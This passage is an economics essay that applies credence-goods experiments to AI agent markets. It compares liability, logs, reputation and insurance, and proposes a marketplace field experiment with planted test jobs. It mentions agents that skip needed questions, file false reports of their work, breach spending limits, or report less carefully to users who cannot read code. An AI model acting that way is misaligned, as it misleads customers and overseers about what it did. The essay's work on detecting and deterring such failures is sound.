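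This result suggests a risk in insurance, one of the proposed remedies for poor control features. A policy that pays for an agent's mistakes might give the buyer less reason to question the vendor's work or bill. An insurer can counteract this by checking claims and charging more for error-prone agents, which nobody did in the repair experiment. The same problem could arise without insurance in a large company, where the employee who reads the agent's reports does not pay for the agent.

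These experiments tested how sellers treat buyers who are badly informed or do not pay. They did not test a remedy. Balafoutas and colleagues mention one field experiment that came closer, Schneider's study of car repairs, which found that mechanics' concern for their reputation did not affect the service. Schneider could not always tell cheating from incompetence, which would also be difficult with AI agents.

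### If liability is hard to enforce

In the 2011 game, the rules prevented a liable seller from undertreating anyone. Real customers have to notice a failure and prove it, and missed questions and false reports are especially hard to prove.

Suppose instead that an undertreated buyer has a chance q of winning compensation of 10, the full value of a solved problem. Undertreatment saves the seller 4, so a selfish seller will treat serious problems properly only if

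10q ≥ 4,

which means that q has to be at least 40%. If a contract limits compensation to a refund of a price of 5, q has to be at least 80%. Below the threshold, selfish sellers undertreat as if there were no rule, and total income falls back from 24 to 12. Some buyers get money back, but their problems remain unsolved. The change would be less abrupt with real people, since some sellers are honest anyway.

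This could also make verifiability much more valuable. In the experiment, adding it to liability achieved nothing because enforcement was already perfect. If logs raised the chance of a successful claim from 25% to 50%, that would exceed the 40% threshold for a selfish seller and double the market's income. Logs and liability would then complement each other, even though each might achieve little alone. As with warranties, this would work better for broken spending limits than for missed questions.

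### If the seller cannot diagnose the problem

Sellers in the game always know whether a problem is serious. An AI agent often can't determine whether a task requires asking the user a question, and its vendor has even less information when training the model.

In the extreme case, a seller can't tell serious problems from minor ones, but liability still requires it to solve them all. It will give every buyer the expensive treatment, and total income will be 4 × (10 − 6) = 16. This is still more than the 12 of a market without rules, but two-thirds of liability's advantage has gone. The equivalent for an AI agent is to ask about everything. If the needless questions left each buyer with a minor problem worse off by more than 2, the market would do better without liability.

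A second difference favours the other remedies. A seller in the game chooses a treatment for each buyer separately, and the Athens drivers adjusted their behaviour to the passenger. An AI vendor that sells everyone the same model can't easily do that, so checks by large customers also protect small ones. Verifiability and reputation should therefore work better for such products than they did among the students. An agent might still infer from a user's messages that she can't read code, and report to her less carefully. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent the same task twice, posing once as an expert and once as a beginner.

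### If buyers share what they know

Buyers in the 2011 game knew only how a seller had treated them. Customers of AI products can also read reviews, incident reports and researchers' findings, so reputation probably has a stronger effect in the AI market than it had in the game. The game also had a known last round, unlike that market.

However, publicity may matter less than detection. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter compare their results with those of Huck, Lünser and Tyran, who studied a similar game in which buyers always discovered bad quality. Reputation had a large effect in that game, and it made no difference whether buyers knew every seller's full history or only their own experience.

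Buyers of AI agents miss many failures, and a shared record of their experiences could make up for some of that. Suppose that each undertreated customer has a 5% chance of noticing. A vendor that undertreats one customer will probably get away with it, but if it undertreats 60, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will notice. A shared record would not help with a failure that none of the customers could recognise.

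With the assumptions relaxed, the ranking therefore depends on the type of failure. For failures that leave clear evidence, such as an unauthorised payment, liability should still rank first. For missed questions and false reports, it could easily fall below the 40% threshold. In that case, the better comparison is the competitive market with reputation and verifiability, where the students achieved 46% of the possible gains. That figure may be too high for AI agents because the students always noticed undertreatment, or too low because they couldn't share what they knew. The game doesn't include auditors, so it can't show where certification would rank.

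### A comparison using real products

An online marketplace where small firms sell the services of AI agents could run the experiment with real vendors. Vendors would agree to receive occasional test jobs without knowing which jobs were tests. Each test job would contain a planted difficulty, like the bad memory module in the repair study, that required either a question to the customer or extra work. The researchers would know the right response, so they could score undertreatment and compare each report with what the agent did.

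The marketplace would randomly assign vendors to one of six arrangements:

- the ordinary terms of sale
- a readable log for the customer after each job
- a public record of each vendor's known failures
- compensation for every failure, decided by researchers who know about the planted difficulty
- compensation only if the customer notices the failure and proves it
- the same compensation with a readable log

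Customers would need to know the terms of their arrangement, and vendors would need enough time to change their agents. Detecting a fall in undertreatment from 50% to 35% would take about 170 independent test jobs per arrangement. But jobs done by the same agent tend to succeed or fail together, so a more realistic plan might use 20 jobs from each of about 57 vendors per arrangement, or more than 300 vendors for six arrangements. A smaller marketplace could move each vendor through several arrangements in random order.

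Comparing the two kinds of compensation without logs would show how much liability depends on perfect enforcement. If customers' claims improved vendors' conduct almost as much as the researchers' decisions did, the ranking from the 2011 experiment would apply to AI products. If customers' claims worked only with a log, legislators would have a reason to require logs along with liability. If vendors improved only when the researchers decided on compensation, the remedy would have to include someone besides the customer to look for failures.
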